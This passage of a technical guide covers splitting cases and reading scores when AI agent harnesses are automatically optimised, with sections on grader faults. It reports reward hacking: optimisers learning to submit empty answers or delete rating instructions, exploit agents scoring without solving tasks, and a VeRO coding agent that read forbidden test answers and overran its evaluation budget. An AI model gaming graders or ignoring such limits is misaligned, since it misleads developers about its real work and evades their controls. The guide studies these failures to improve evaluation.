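This suggests that an edit can improve results during a search on hard tasks, where there are few successes to break, and then worsen them on a family where the seed usually succeeds. The exact shares are uncertain because ordinary variation between runs also adds to the "fixed" and "broken" counts.

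TransHarness tries to cause fewer failures on tasks the agent already solved by adding instructions that appear only in certain situations and ask the agent to check something against the current task. One draft told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model flagged that some failures could be unrelated to the agent's change, so the final version tells the agent to fix the failures it caused and report the rest. When the researchers replaced such checks with fixed corrections, the score on DeepSWE dropped from 76.4% to 65.5%, well below the seed's score. This fits the view that procedures carry over to different tasks better than ready-made answers do.

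TransHarness raised the score in all twelve combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by an average of 3.5 points. The 95% intervals for the gains of its two best-scoring configurations include zero, so the gain across all twelve is stronger evidence than either of those two results. One configuration gained 14.6 points on the 16 DeepSWE tasks whose combination of requirements never occurred in the search, but that is only seven more passes out of 48 runs.

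**Unrelated benchmarks and other models.** *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that records its successes and failures during the search. Before starting each new case, the harness retrieves similar records and adjusts itself, without seeing the answer. The researchers ran the search on Terminal-Bench and then tested the harness on six benchmarks, whose subjects included law, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests.

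Three scores rose by 3 to 6 points and three hardly moved, including HumanEvalFix, which was already at 100%. The scores are consistent with test sets of 17 and 33 cases, which would make each rise equal to just one more passed case.

Huang and colleagues also moved the harness from GPT-5.3-Codex to six other models without a new search. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, by 4 to 23 points. This is better evidence that the harness does more than correct one model's habits. But all six models ran the same 18 held-out tasks, so the results provide little evidence about other tasks. If a few of the 18 happened to suit the harness, those tasks could have raised several models' scores.

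### One benchmark behind an average

The 12.5-point gain in the table's last row is the largest of the averages over whole benchmarks, but most of it comes from one benchmark. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses*, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 56 points on one of the five unseen benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents. On the other four, it gained 1.6 points on average, with an interval that includes zero.

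The cause was that the seed had no limit on output length. A broad search could print tens of millions of characters, which crashed the seed on 65 of the 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks. The evolved harness shortened long outputs and answered 57 of those 65 correctly.

The improvement on BrowseComp-Plus is real transfer, since the search had never used that benchmark. But the fix helps only where outputs are too long, so the gain on a benchmark without that problem would probably be much closer to 1.6 points than to 12.5.

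The published 95% interval for the average gain, 8.6 to 16.3 points, covers uncertainty about the tasks within these five benchmarks. A claim about other benchmarks must also account for the spread between the five, whose gains were 0, 0.1, 0.6, 5.7 and 56 points, with a standard deviation of about 24. If the five were a random sample of benchmarks, a rough interval for the average gain would run from −18 to +43 points. Because one result is so far from the rest, the average is a poor guide to the gain on another benchmark, and the separate scores are more useful.

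### Why searching across several domains may help

Mixing domains in the search could favour edits that transfer. An instruction to run Python's test command after every change does no harm if all the search cases are Python repairs, but if the search also includes banking conversations and document research, it will waste steps or cause errors that the optimiser may detect. Faults that appear in several domains, such as overlong outputs, are also easier to identify as problems with the harness itself.

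This works only if the optimiser reacts to the harm. In the multi-task study, the optimiser was given 12 tasks from each of five domains in every round, but its search never compared the scores of old and new versions of the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness, like GPT-5.6 Luna's, lost customers' requests in the banking tasks when it deleted old messages. After Sol's first search, the banking score was below the seed's, even though every round had included banking tasks.

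Variety also makes optimisation harder. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, showed no clear gain from the mixed search. When it then continued on a single benchmark, Claw-Eval, where nearly all the training tasks involving images had timed out, it found the problem immediately and gained 17 points on held-out image tasks. The study did not compare the mixed search with single-domain searches of the same size, so the benefit of mixing is plausible but untested.

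The later Claw-Eval search also shows how a harness can get worse at earlier tasks. To protect earlier gains, each round included 20 old tasks that the agent had already solved. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the original five benchmarks still fell by 2.7 points. Most of the drop came from GAIA2, which simulates a phone, where the score fell from 47% to 38%. A new rule had made one category of GAIA2 task impossible, and none of the 20 old tasks belonged to that category.

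### When a low score is not failed transfer

A shifted test family can be harder than the public cases. In the VERSE study, Meta-Harness's chosen harness passed 39.2% of the March tasks and 28.7% of the July tasks, a drop of 10.5 points. The seed, which nobody had tuned to either set, also dropped by 6.5 points, so the July tasks were harder for this agent. Only the remaining 4.0 points are a loss of the harness's gain over the seed.

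Developers therefore need to run the seed on every family and compare gains rather than raw scores. The same applies to ARC-AGI-3, whose public and hidden games may differ in difficulty.

Comparing gains has limits because the room for improvement varies between families. A seed that passes 98% of a family can gain at most 2 points, and no harness will show a gain on a family that is far too hard. A small gain may also mean that the edits missed a fixable fault because the search never encountered it. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's search used any Claw-Eval tasks, its harness scored 0.1 points above the seed on that benchmark. After two rounds of search on Claw-Eval tasks, it gained another 2.5 points overall and 10.4 on image tasks.

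### When a shifted family becomes validation

A shifted test family, like a holdout, becomes a validation set once a team uses its scores to help choose the harness. If a team picks among five Python-tuned harnesses by their scores on 40 Go tasks, it needs to measure the winner's success rate on new Go tasks before reporting it.

The choice also changes what the Go score can show. Before the choice, it showed how a harness tuned on Python does in a language that had no influence on it. Once Go has influenced the harness, new Go tasks would give an unbiased score for Go, but testing transfer to an unfamiliar language would require one that the team hasn't used.

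The second phase of *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* added the ten longer tasks to the search, and GEPA's pass rate on all 22 tasks rose from 54.5% to 72.7%. This gain doesn't measure transfer, because GEPA now had access to every task and had again added lessons for individual tasks, expanding its prompt from 103 lines to 195. It may still be a real improvement for a developer who only needs those 22 tasks done.

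## Grading faults that all splits share

The four splits differ in their cases and in what the optimiser sees, but developers usually score them all with the same grader. Hidden cases expose tricks that depend on particular cases, such as copying the public labels in AgentPressureBench, but a trick that exploits the shared grader can raise the score on every split.

### A grader that accepts empty answers

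Suppose a grader wrongly passes an empty answer on 20% of the cases in every split, and the agent can solve half of all cases, including half of the faulty ones. The seed harness always submits an attempt, so it scores 50%.

The optimiser then finds that empty answers sometimes pass, and has the agent submit nothing when it is stuck. The agent is stuck on half of the cases and now passes a fifth of those, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points to its score. If the optimiser also learns to recognise from the inputs which 20% of cases accept an empty answer, the agent can skip all of them. It then passes those cases without solving any, and still solves half of the remaining 80%.

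| Harness | Cases truly solved | Public score | Validation score | Holdout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, always submits an attempt | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Submits nothing when stuck | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Skips every case where an empty answer passes | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Apart from chance variation, all three harnesses have a generalisation gap of zero, even though one has become worse at the task. Limiting feedback doesn't help, because a one-bit reply is enough to show that the edit raises the score. A larger holdout would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated 60%.

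The airline part of τ-bench has a similar fault. In 38% of its tasks, the user asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

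Scoring code can have the same effect. In one of Wahi's systems, a language model rated software from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its prompt to bring the ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite deleted the rating instructions, so the model stopped producing ratings. The scoring code recorded each missing rating as a 3, which was closer to the human average than the model's real ratings were. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken prompt.

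### Independent inputs and independent evaluators

E(H) has so far stood for the success rate on new cases, which in practice means the rate according to the grader. Let T(H) be the share of those cases that the harness truly solves. The error in a score then has two parts:

S(H) − T(H) = [S(H) − E(H)] + [E(H) − T(H)]

On average, the first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is the grading error.

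*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes independent inputs from independent evaluators. New inputs scored by the same judge can expose memorised cases but miss a shortcut that works on that judge across inputs. A second evaluator can expose that shortcut, but scoring the same inputs again doesn't test the agent on new ones. A private holdout normally has new inputs but the same evaluator, so it can miss such shortcuts.

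As Wahi notes, a grader that adds the same amount to every score still ranks candidates correctly. If it gave every harness 5 points too many, the measured gains would still be right. Grading errors cause harm when they grow during the search. In the example above, the error is zero for the seed, 10 points for the harness that submits nothing when stuck, and 20 points for the one that skips cases.

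Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed such growth on unseen inputs. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini awarding credit for each item on a checklist, and regularly tested it on 300 unseen prompts per subject. GPT-4o-mini's scores on these prompts rose sharply, while scores from a panel of three stronger models rose much less and levelled off. On the medical prompts, the share of newly credited items that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%.

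The study changed the model's weights rather than a harness, and the panel can make mistakes too. But it is direct evidence that exploiting a grader carries over to new inputs.

### How large grading errors can be

Zhu and colleagues turned past benchmark faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist asks whether a pass means that the agent did the task, and whether doing the task requires the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Seven benchmarks had faults of the first kind and seven of the second. The researchers conclude that such faults can overstate or understate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. That is an extreme, as on the software benchmark SWE-Lancer, where an agent could score 100% without completing a task. Their other estimates are lower:

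| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Passes an agent that does nothing | 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | Counts some attacks that did not work | About 33 points too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Tests miss some incorrect programs | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Matches text loosely and uses an unchecked language-model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
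| OSWorld, browser tasks | Expects old versions of websites | 28 points too low |

Some of these figures are upper limits. The 38 points apply to an agent that does nothing, but an agent that looks up the ticket and correctly refuses the request deserves to pass. In OSWorld, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so the estimate is right only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

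*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit eight benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. This shows how high an exploit can score, but it doesn't show that any published score came from one.

*Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Many of the harness searches described earlier used at least one of these benchmarks. The edits those studies describe show no sign of such an exploit, but the held-out scores alone could not have ruled one out.

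### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits of two software benchmarks found many faults that lower scores. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

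The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that fixed every described bug but never guessed a hidden requirement might score only about 84%.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the audit could not measure how often the tests accept incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found incorrect fixes passing on 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark's tests can therefore be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

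OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the later audit of SWE-bench Pro, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some faults again caused correct work to be rejected, but others let incomplete fixes pass. This second kind of fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

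If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passes only sound tasks can score at most 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks may have had weak tests, and on others the agent may have guessed, remembered or looked up a hidden requirement.

Tests that are too strict usually hide part of an improvement. If the tests for 30% of tasks reject every correct solution, a true gain of 10 points, spread evenly across tasks, appears as 7. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found a similar effect in training. When the grader's random errors tended to lower scores, the score understated the trained model's performance.

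Strict graders can still mislead an optimiser. In Wahi's contract-review system, an import error had labelled contracts without required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the grader counted its reports as mistakes. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score and made the agent worse.

Hidden requirements also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't explicitly ask for. A harness that encouraged such recall could score higher on every split without getting better at fixing unfamiliar bugs.

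OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so developers can't use its audit to remove the broken tasks from their own results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that benchmark scores should come with a record of such audits and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Checking the grader

A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes. In the empty-answer example, a grader that rejects all empty answers would give the three harnesses 50%, 50% and 40%, exposing both false gains. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a stronger grader, the share of new medical credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many such errors, but they were similar in kind. For example, it also accepted answers that met only one of two requirements.

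Graders that use the same checklist all miss what it leaves out. Even when a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A human expert or a test that runs the finished program is therefore likely to be a better check than another language model with the same instructions. If the search also uses this second grader, the optimiser can learn to exploit both.

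Human review of sampled runs can estimate the grading error directly:

true success ≈ score × share of passes confirmed + (1 − score) × share of failures overturned

For the harness that submits nothing when stuck, this gives 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 0 = 50%. One pass in six is false, so a reviewer who checks 20 random passes has a 97% chance of finding at least one false pass. If only one in 50 were false, the reviewer would need to check about 150 passes for a 95% chance. Reviewers should sample failures too, because checking only passes won't find correct work that the grader rejected. But human review is expensive and fallible. The two SWE-bench Pro reviews differed by 49 tasks.

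Developers can also test a grader on solutions they know are wrong. The easiest such test is to run an agent that does nothing, which would have revealed the τ-bench fault. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents the simulated-phone benchmark mentioned earlier, describes altering reference solutions in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong, then checking whether the grader marks them correctly. The correct variants can reveal grading that is too strict.

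Impossible tasks serve a similar purpose. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes research that used task variants on which any pass indicates cheating. A pass on a case that no agent could pass without cheating led Wahi to discover that agents were reading answers left in their environment. But this method would miss an exploit that works only on ordinary cases.

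Tests with prepared solutions find only the faults they cover. In training experiments with an early version of the Gaia2 grader, the agent learned to produce outputs that the grader wrongly accepted, and the researchers had to add another check. Automated attacks can find more faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a system that found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks. The system also alternated attacks and repairs, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws.

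Repairs can make a grader too strict. If τ-bench failed every run that left the database unchanged, it would reject agents that correctly refuse impossible requests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) therefore checks after each repair that an agent can still complete the task legitimately.

Reading traces can show that an agent passed without doing the work. It is less useful when weak tests accepted an honest but wrong fix, because the trace looks like ordinary work. An AI reader can also misjudge a trace or program. One of Wahi's judges scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert scored it 1 because the program never released memory and would crash under sustained load.

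Rewriting that judge's instructions four times did not increase its exact agreement with the reference ratings. Asking for reasons before the rating raised agreement from 46% with the original prompt to 52%, a gain of only three programs out of 54. Most of the reference ratings came from another language model.

### Would a shifted test family reveal the fault?

A trick learned on one kind of task will fail on another if it depends on the task, but it will still work if it depends on a grader that both kinds share. OpenAI says many tests are too strict because the projects' developers wrote them to check one particular change. Replacing Python bugs with Go bugs doesn't fix this if the new tests were written the same way.

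A grading fault can affect one task family more than another, even when both use the same grader. Impossible requests make up 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks but only 6% of its retail tasks, and an agent that does nothing passes them. If an agent gets stuck on half of the impossible requests in each family, doing nothing when stuck adds 19 points on airline tasks and 3 on retail tasks. A developer would see most of the gain disappear on retail tasks, but might conclude that a real improvement had failed to transfer.

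If the developer changes the grader along with the tasks, either change could explain a lost gain. To find out which did, the developer can save the seed harness's and the new harness's outputs on the original tasks and score both sets with the new grader. If the gain disappears there too, the two graders score the original outputs differently, and a person needs to inspect the outputs in dispute. If the gain remains on the original tasks but not on the shifted ones, the change of tasks caused the loss.

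## Designing a four-part suite and reading its results

A developer with a sound grader still has to decide how many cases each split needs, which cases go where, and how to interpret results that differ between splits. HarnessOpt-Bench, an August 2026 benchmark in which AI models compete as optimisers, is a useful example because it uses three of the four splits.

### HarnessOpt-Bench step by step

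Ursekar and colleagues built the benchmark from four existing ones: OfficeQA (questions about documents), BrowseComp-Plus, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA (assistant tasks that take several steps). They put 20% of each into a development set, 40% into a validation set and 40% into a test set. Each search works as follows:

1. The optimiser receives a simple seed harness. It can edit almost any file, but it can't change the agent's model, the environment or the grader.
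2. It can run any version on development cases, and it sees their inputs, individual results and traces.
3. It can also run any version on validation cases, but it receives only an aggregate score.
4. A budget limits it to the equivalent of four full passes through each of these two sets, and caps the tokens that the agent may use.
5. It nominates one version, and a separate server runs that version three times on every test case.

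The test cases, the model providers' passwords and the budget counter are outside the optimiser's sandbox because written rules are not enough. In an experiment in the *VeRO* study, Ursekar and colleagues told a coding agent not to look at the test data but did not block access to it. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the agent checked the dataset's structure and printed a test question with its answer. It also ran at least nine training evaluations on a budget of eight.

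HarnessOpt-Bench reports a normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

g = (final test score − seed test score) / (1 − seed test score)

On OfficeQA, the seed scored 34.1%, which left 65.9 points to gain. The best optimiser gained 63% of those points, so its harness scored about 76%. The table shows the best average result on each benchmark, converted back into a test score, alongside the best score from five existing harnesses that the optimisers had not edited.

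| Benchmark | Test cases | Seed | Best optimised harness | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 99 | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 66 | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 36 | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA | 66 | 0% | 49% | 51% |

The gains over the seeds are large partly because the seeds are weak. GAIA's seed doesn't work at all, and on Terminal-Bench the best optimised harness still scored 15 points below an existing one. Reporting only the gain over a weak seed can make a mediocre harness look impressive.

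Ursekar and colleagues scored the same harnesses twice on the same cases to decide which differences were large enough to count. The typical discrepancy between the two scores, adjusted for averaging over three runs, gives a "resolution band" of 0.035 to 0.066 in normalised gain, and they treat any smaller difference as unresolved. By this standard, the choice of optimiser model clearly mattered, changing the gain by 0.142 on average. The harness that the optimiser itself ran in mattered less, changing the gain by 0.079.

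The band, about 4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, covers variation between runs but not the choice of cases. If the seed and the new harness consistently differ on 30% of tasks, testing on only 36 tasks adds a 95% margin of about 18 points. The band therefore works for comparing optimisers on these 36 tasks but is far too narrow to support a claim about terminal tasks in general.

In most runs, the final test score was lower than the optimiser's best validation score. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so would harder test cases, and the study doesn't separate the two. Comparing the gains over the seed on both sets would help distinguish them.

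### Validation scores for a single case

The optimiser chooses which validation cases to run, and Ursekar and colleagues describe no minimum number. If the software has no minimum either, the optimiser can learn a case's result by requesting the score for that case alone, without subtracting one total from another.

The largest validation set has 98 cases, so 98 requests would reveal every result for one harness and use one of the four passes. The paper gives the request cap as 100 in one place and 200 in another, which would allow this once or twice, respectively.

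The optimiser still wouldn't see the inputs or traces, so it would know which cases fail but not why. Contestants probably didn't exploit this, since the median optimiser made only eight requests. The test score would remain a fair measure either way, but aggregate-only feedback would no longer protect the validation scores.

Operators can close the gap by accepting requests only for the whole validation set or, for cheap checks, one fixed subset.

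### Compromises when cases are scarce

Many benchmarks are too small for a three-way split. GAIA's official test answers are private, so in *VeRO* Ursekar and colleagues used 50 of the available questions for the search and 87 for both validation and the final score. They had considered splitting them into three smaller sets, but expected individual questions to dominate the scores.

The seed scored 7% on GAIA. If an optimiser tried eight versions that were no better than the seed, the top score on 87 questions would be about 4 points too high on average. The best optimiser gained 19 points, far more than this selection bias could explain. A restricted optimiser, which could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings, gained 4 points, so its result is no evidence of improvement.

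For GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, the researchers made the opposite compromise. They used 98 questions for the search, kept 100 as a holdout and had no validation set. They chose the winner by its public score alone, which increases the risk of choosing an overfitted harness, but the holdout still measures that harness fairly. This is the better compromise when others will rely on the result.

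The search and the final score both used all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. The best of three searches raised the number of passes from 27 to 33, with 12 tasks newly passed and 6 newly failed. If the edits made no difference, a net gain of 6 among the 18 tasks that changed would be only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, so the result would be weak even on tasks the optimiser had not used.

Small sets also gave the optimisers misleading scores during the search. One harness passed 9 of 20 Terminal-Bench tasks (45%) but only 27 of the full 89 (30%), the same number as the seed. In a search on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the score on 60 validation cases rose from 78% to 92%, but the improvement did not appear on 486 test cases.

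### Which cases go where

A developer can divide a pool of cases in four steps:

1. Group related cases. Two reports of the same bug, several questions about one document, or tasks made from one template belong in the same split. Otherwise the optimiser can learn part of a hidden answer from a public case.
2. Reserve whole families for the shifted set, such as every task in one language or on one website.
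3. Balance difficulty. Run the seed a few times on the remaining cases, sort the groups into easy, medium and hard, and divide each band randomly among the other three splits.
4. Save the list of cases before the search starts, and don't change it after seeing results.

Cases from the same software repository normally count as related too, because an optimiser can learn a project's test commands and conventions from the public bugs and apply them to the hidden ones. If the agent will only work on those projects, this knowledge is useful, and the developer can instead give each split the same mix of repositories, as Ding and colleagues did with SWE-bench Verified. Grouping by repository would have been awkward there because almost half the tasks come from Django and would all have to go into one split.

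A random split alone may leave the sets unequal in difficulty. In *OmniHarness-RSI*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2026) tuned an agent that answers questions about videos with sound. They randomly divided each benchmark into search, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 40:10:50. On OmniVideoBench, the seed agent scored 40.1% on the search set, 56.8% on validation and 42.2% on the test set.

After the search, the agent scored 64.2% on validation and 48.4% on the test set. Most of this gap of almost 16 points existed before the search, when the seed's scores already differed by almost 15 points, so it would be a mistake to read it as severe overfitting. The search raised the two scores by similar amounts, 7.4 points on validation and 6.2 on the test set. Balancing the two splits by the seed's results would have prevented the confusion. The seed then needs fresh runs for its baseline, because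 chance helped decide which cases looked easy in the first runs.

A developer who reserves families has to change something that a shortcut might rely on. Ding and colleagues kept three of ALFWorld's six task types out of the search and tested one familiar type in a new room. The harness that never called the language model still succeeded in 93.3% of the test games because the simulator's rules and object locations stayed the same.

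### Cases for diagnosis or for precision

Making a case public helps the optimiser find faults, but the case can then no longer be used to measure success on new cases. The table shows how several studies divided their cases. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error on the final gain if the seed and the new harness get different results on 20% of cases.

*HarnessFlow* (2026), which presents a tree search over candidate harnesses, used a third of each benchmark for the search and kept the other two thirds for the final test.

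| Study and benchmark | Public or search | Separate validation | Final test | Margin on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ursekar and colleagues, OfficeQA | 49 | 98 | 99 | ±9 points |
| Ursekar and colleagues, MATH | 59 | 60 | 486 | ±4 points |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45 | 10 | 34 | ±15 points |
| Ding and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 48 | 24 | 50 | ±12 points |
| *HarnessFlow*, SWE-bench Verified | 100 | None | 200 | ±6 points |
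| *HarnessCompass*, SWE-bench Verified | 50 | None | 450 | ±4 points |

A fairly small public set is enough to find common faults. A fault that affects 5% of cases has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among 50 independent cases. A fault that affects 1% has only a 39% chance, so a larger public set mainly helps with rare faults. But one example of a fault may not be enough to repair it well, and a very small set makes it easier for the optimiser to write rules that fit only those cases.

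Optimisers may also need less diagnostic detail than developers expect. In HarnessOpt-Bench, they requested detailed parts of traces only 16 times in 111 runs, and those that used more of their actions to read evaluation results tended to gain less. This is only a correlation, and the optimisers could already see which development cases had failed.

A validation set is usually worth including. In 16 searches, Ding and colleagues compared choosing the harness by its validation score with choosing it by its public score. Choosing by validation gave a better test result in 10 searches and a worse one in 6. It raised the average test score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, even with only 24 validation tasks, but by less than 1 point on LiveMath. In the *VERSE* study, Wang and colleagues found that on tests similar to the search tasks, the harness chosen by validation did at least as well as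 the last harness in 15 of 18 runs.

With a few hundred cases, a developer can reasonably start by making about a sixth of them public, using a sixth for validation, and putting a third each in the holdout and the shifted families. The public set can be larger if the developer mainly wants to find faults, and the holdout should be larger if they need to report a small gain.

### Reading four scores from 600 cases

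Suppose a developer divides 600 cases in this way, with five shifted families of 40 cases each. The seed scores 40% on every split. An optimiser then edits the harness for many rounds, and the developer picks the version with the best validation score.

The intervals below assume that the cases are independent, that each is run once, and that the two harnesses disagree on 40% of the public cases and 20% of the others. The 95% margin is approximately 1.96 × √((d − g²)/n), where g is the gain, d is the share of cases on which the harnesses disagree, and n is the number of cases.

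| Split | Cases | Seed | New harness | Gain | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 | 40% | 70% | +30 points | +19 to +41 |
| Validation | 100 | 40% | 52% | +12 points | +4 to +20 |
| Holdout | 200 | 40% | 48% | +8 points | +2 to +14 |
| Shifted | 200 | 40% | 41% | +1 point | −5 to +7 |

The public and validation intervals are too optimistic as estimates for new cases, because they don't allow for the search that produced the harness.

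The holdout gain is the main result, and it is decent evidence that the new harness does better on new cases of the same kind, but the true gain could be from 2 to 14 points. The gain may also come from using more computation or exploiting the grader. Running the seed with the same computation and reviewing a sample of passes would test these explanations.

The public gain exceeds the holdout gain by 22 points, with an interval of about 10 to 34. The random choice of cases is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and most of the public gain probably doesn't carry over to unseen cases. The developer can't tell from the scores whether the optimiser stored answers, wrote narrow rules or was lucky, and has to read the edits to find out. The public set could also happen to contain more cases of a fault that the optimiser repaired, even though the seed scores the same on both sets.

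The validation gain is 4 points larger than the holdout gain, but the interval for that difference runs from −6 to +14. Choosing the best of six equally good candidates would produce a 4-point excess on average if any two of them disagreed on 20% of cases. The difference is therefore about as large as mild selection bias would produce, but it could also be chance. It is not evidence that the optimiser exploited the validation feedback.

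The holdout gain is clearly above zero and the shifted gain is not, but the 7-point difference between them is uncertain, with an interval from −2 to +16. The shifted gain could be as large as 7 points for these five families, and the uncertainty is greater for families outside the test. So the developer can report that the test found no clear gain on the shifted families, but not that the harness fails to transfer.

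The five families may also differ widely despite the average gain of 1 point. For example, gains of 15, 5, 0, −5 and −10 points would produce that average. With 40 cases per family, the margin of error for each is about 14 points, so much of that spread could be noise. The 10-point loss doesn't prove that an edit was harmful, but that family is a good place to look for one.

If the developer had moved 100 holdout cases to the public set, the same 8-point holdout gain would have had an interval from about −1 to +17. That interval includes zero, so the developer could not have been confident that the new harness was better than the seed, although the optimiser might have found more faults with the extra public cases.

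### Other patterns of gains

| Gains over the seed | Likely causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Large on validation, near zero on the holdout | Selection bias, many validation queries or a small holdout | Count the candidates and test the winner on new cases |
| Public gain rises each round while the holdout gain falls | Later edits fit only the public cases | Use validation to choose an earlier version |
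| Similar on all splits | Real improvement, extra computation or a flaw in every split | Match the seed's computation and review passes |
| Positive on the holdout, negative on one shifted family | An edit that suits one kind of task and hinders another | Read the traces of newly failed cases |
| Larger on a shifted family than on the holdout | More cases of a fault that the optimiser repaired, or chance | Count that fault in the seed's traces |
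| Near zero everywhere | Fixes and new failures cancel out, or the model is near its limit | List the cases whose results changed |

*EMHO* (2026), a study of harness search for agents that control robots or simulated bodies, describes several runs in which the search score kept rising or held steady while the held-out score levelled off or fell.

Similar gains on all splits can hide a shared flaw, as on LiveMath. The answer option that can be recognized as correct without solving the problem also appears in 53 of the 124 test questions. With the smallest model, the evolved harness answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, a difference hidden by the overall test score of 60%. After reading the edits to the harness, a developer can score the cases that trigger a suspicious rule separately from the rest.

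*VeRO* gives examples of two other patterns. In one search, an optimiser added a multi-step verification tool, which raised the GAIA score by 5.7 points but lowered the score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, by 17.8 points. The tool helped with complicated questions but interfered with simple ones. In another search, the Terminal-Bench score didn't change because the six tasks the harness newly passed were offset by six it newly failed.

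The gain can also be larger after a shift. Ma and colleagues tuned one harness on WorldSense, another benchmark of videos with sound, and then tested it on OmniVideoBench. Its score rose by 12.1 points, about twice the gain of the harness tuned on OmniVideoBench itself. The WorldSense search may have found a more widely useful repair, but the difference may also be due to luck, since they ran only one search on each benchmark.

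### When a holdout has to change its role

Developers can follow these rules for retiring a holdout or giving it another role:

- If a team goes on improving the agent after seeing the holdout score, the set becomes validation for that team. In principle the team could ignore the score, but nobody can check that it did.
- If the optimiser or anyone editing the harness sees the inputs, traces or individual results, those cases become public.
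- If the questions or answers appear online, the set can no longer serve as a holdout for models trained after that date. It can still test older models that have no web access.
- If the set is saturated, it can join the public cases as a check that new edits don't break old abilities.
- Cases never move back from public to validation, or from validation to holdout.

Technical failures need a separate rule. For example, if a test machine crashes during the final evaluation, someone outside the development team can inspect the traces and repair it so that the developers don't see the cases.

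The operator needs new cases before the old holdout is used up. Keeping half of the 200 holdout cases in reserve would have made it unclear whether the 8-point gain in the example was real, so collecting new cases is better if the budget allows. When the new holdout is ready, the operator can run the seed and the latest harness on it. Those scores give later gains a common baseline, even if the new cases are harder.

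HarnessOpt-Bench has this problem too. Its test cases are hidden from the optimiser during a run, but Ursekar and colleagues published lists of the cases in each split. If an optimiser's developers read the test cases or adjust their method after each test score, the test set becomes a public or validation set for the design of the optimiser. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that future versions vary the cases, tools and graders slightly from run to run.

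### What to disclose

Readers can judge a reported gain only if they know how the developer obtained it. A report should include:

- the source and size of each split, how the developer grouped related cases, and when the split became final
- what the optimiser could see of each split, including any scores on subsets
- the number of searches, candidates and validation queries, including abandoned searches
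- the rule for choosing the winner, and every occasion on which anyone saw a holdout score
- the exact versions of the seed, the models and the grader
- the computation that the search used, and the computation per case for the seed and the final harness
- the scores of both harnesses on every split and shifted family, with the number of runs per case and intervals that allow for the choice of cases
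- how the score counts crashes and timeouts

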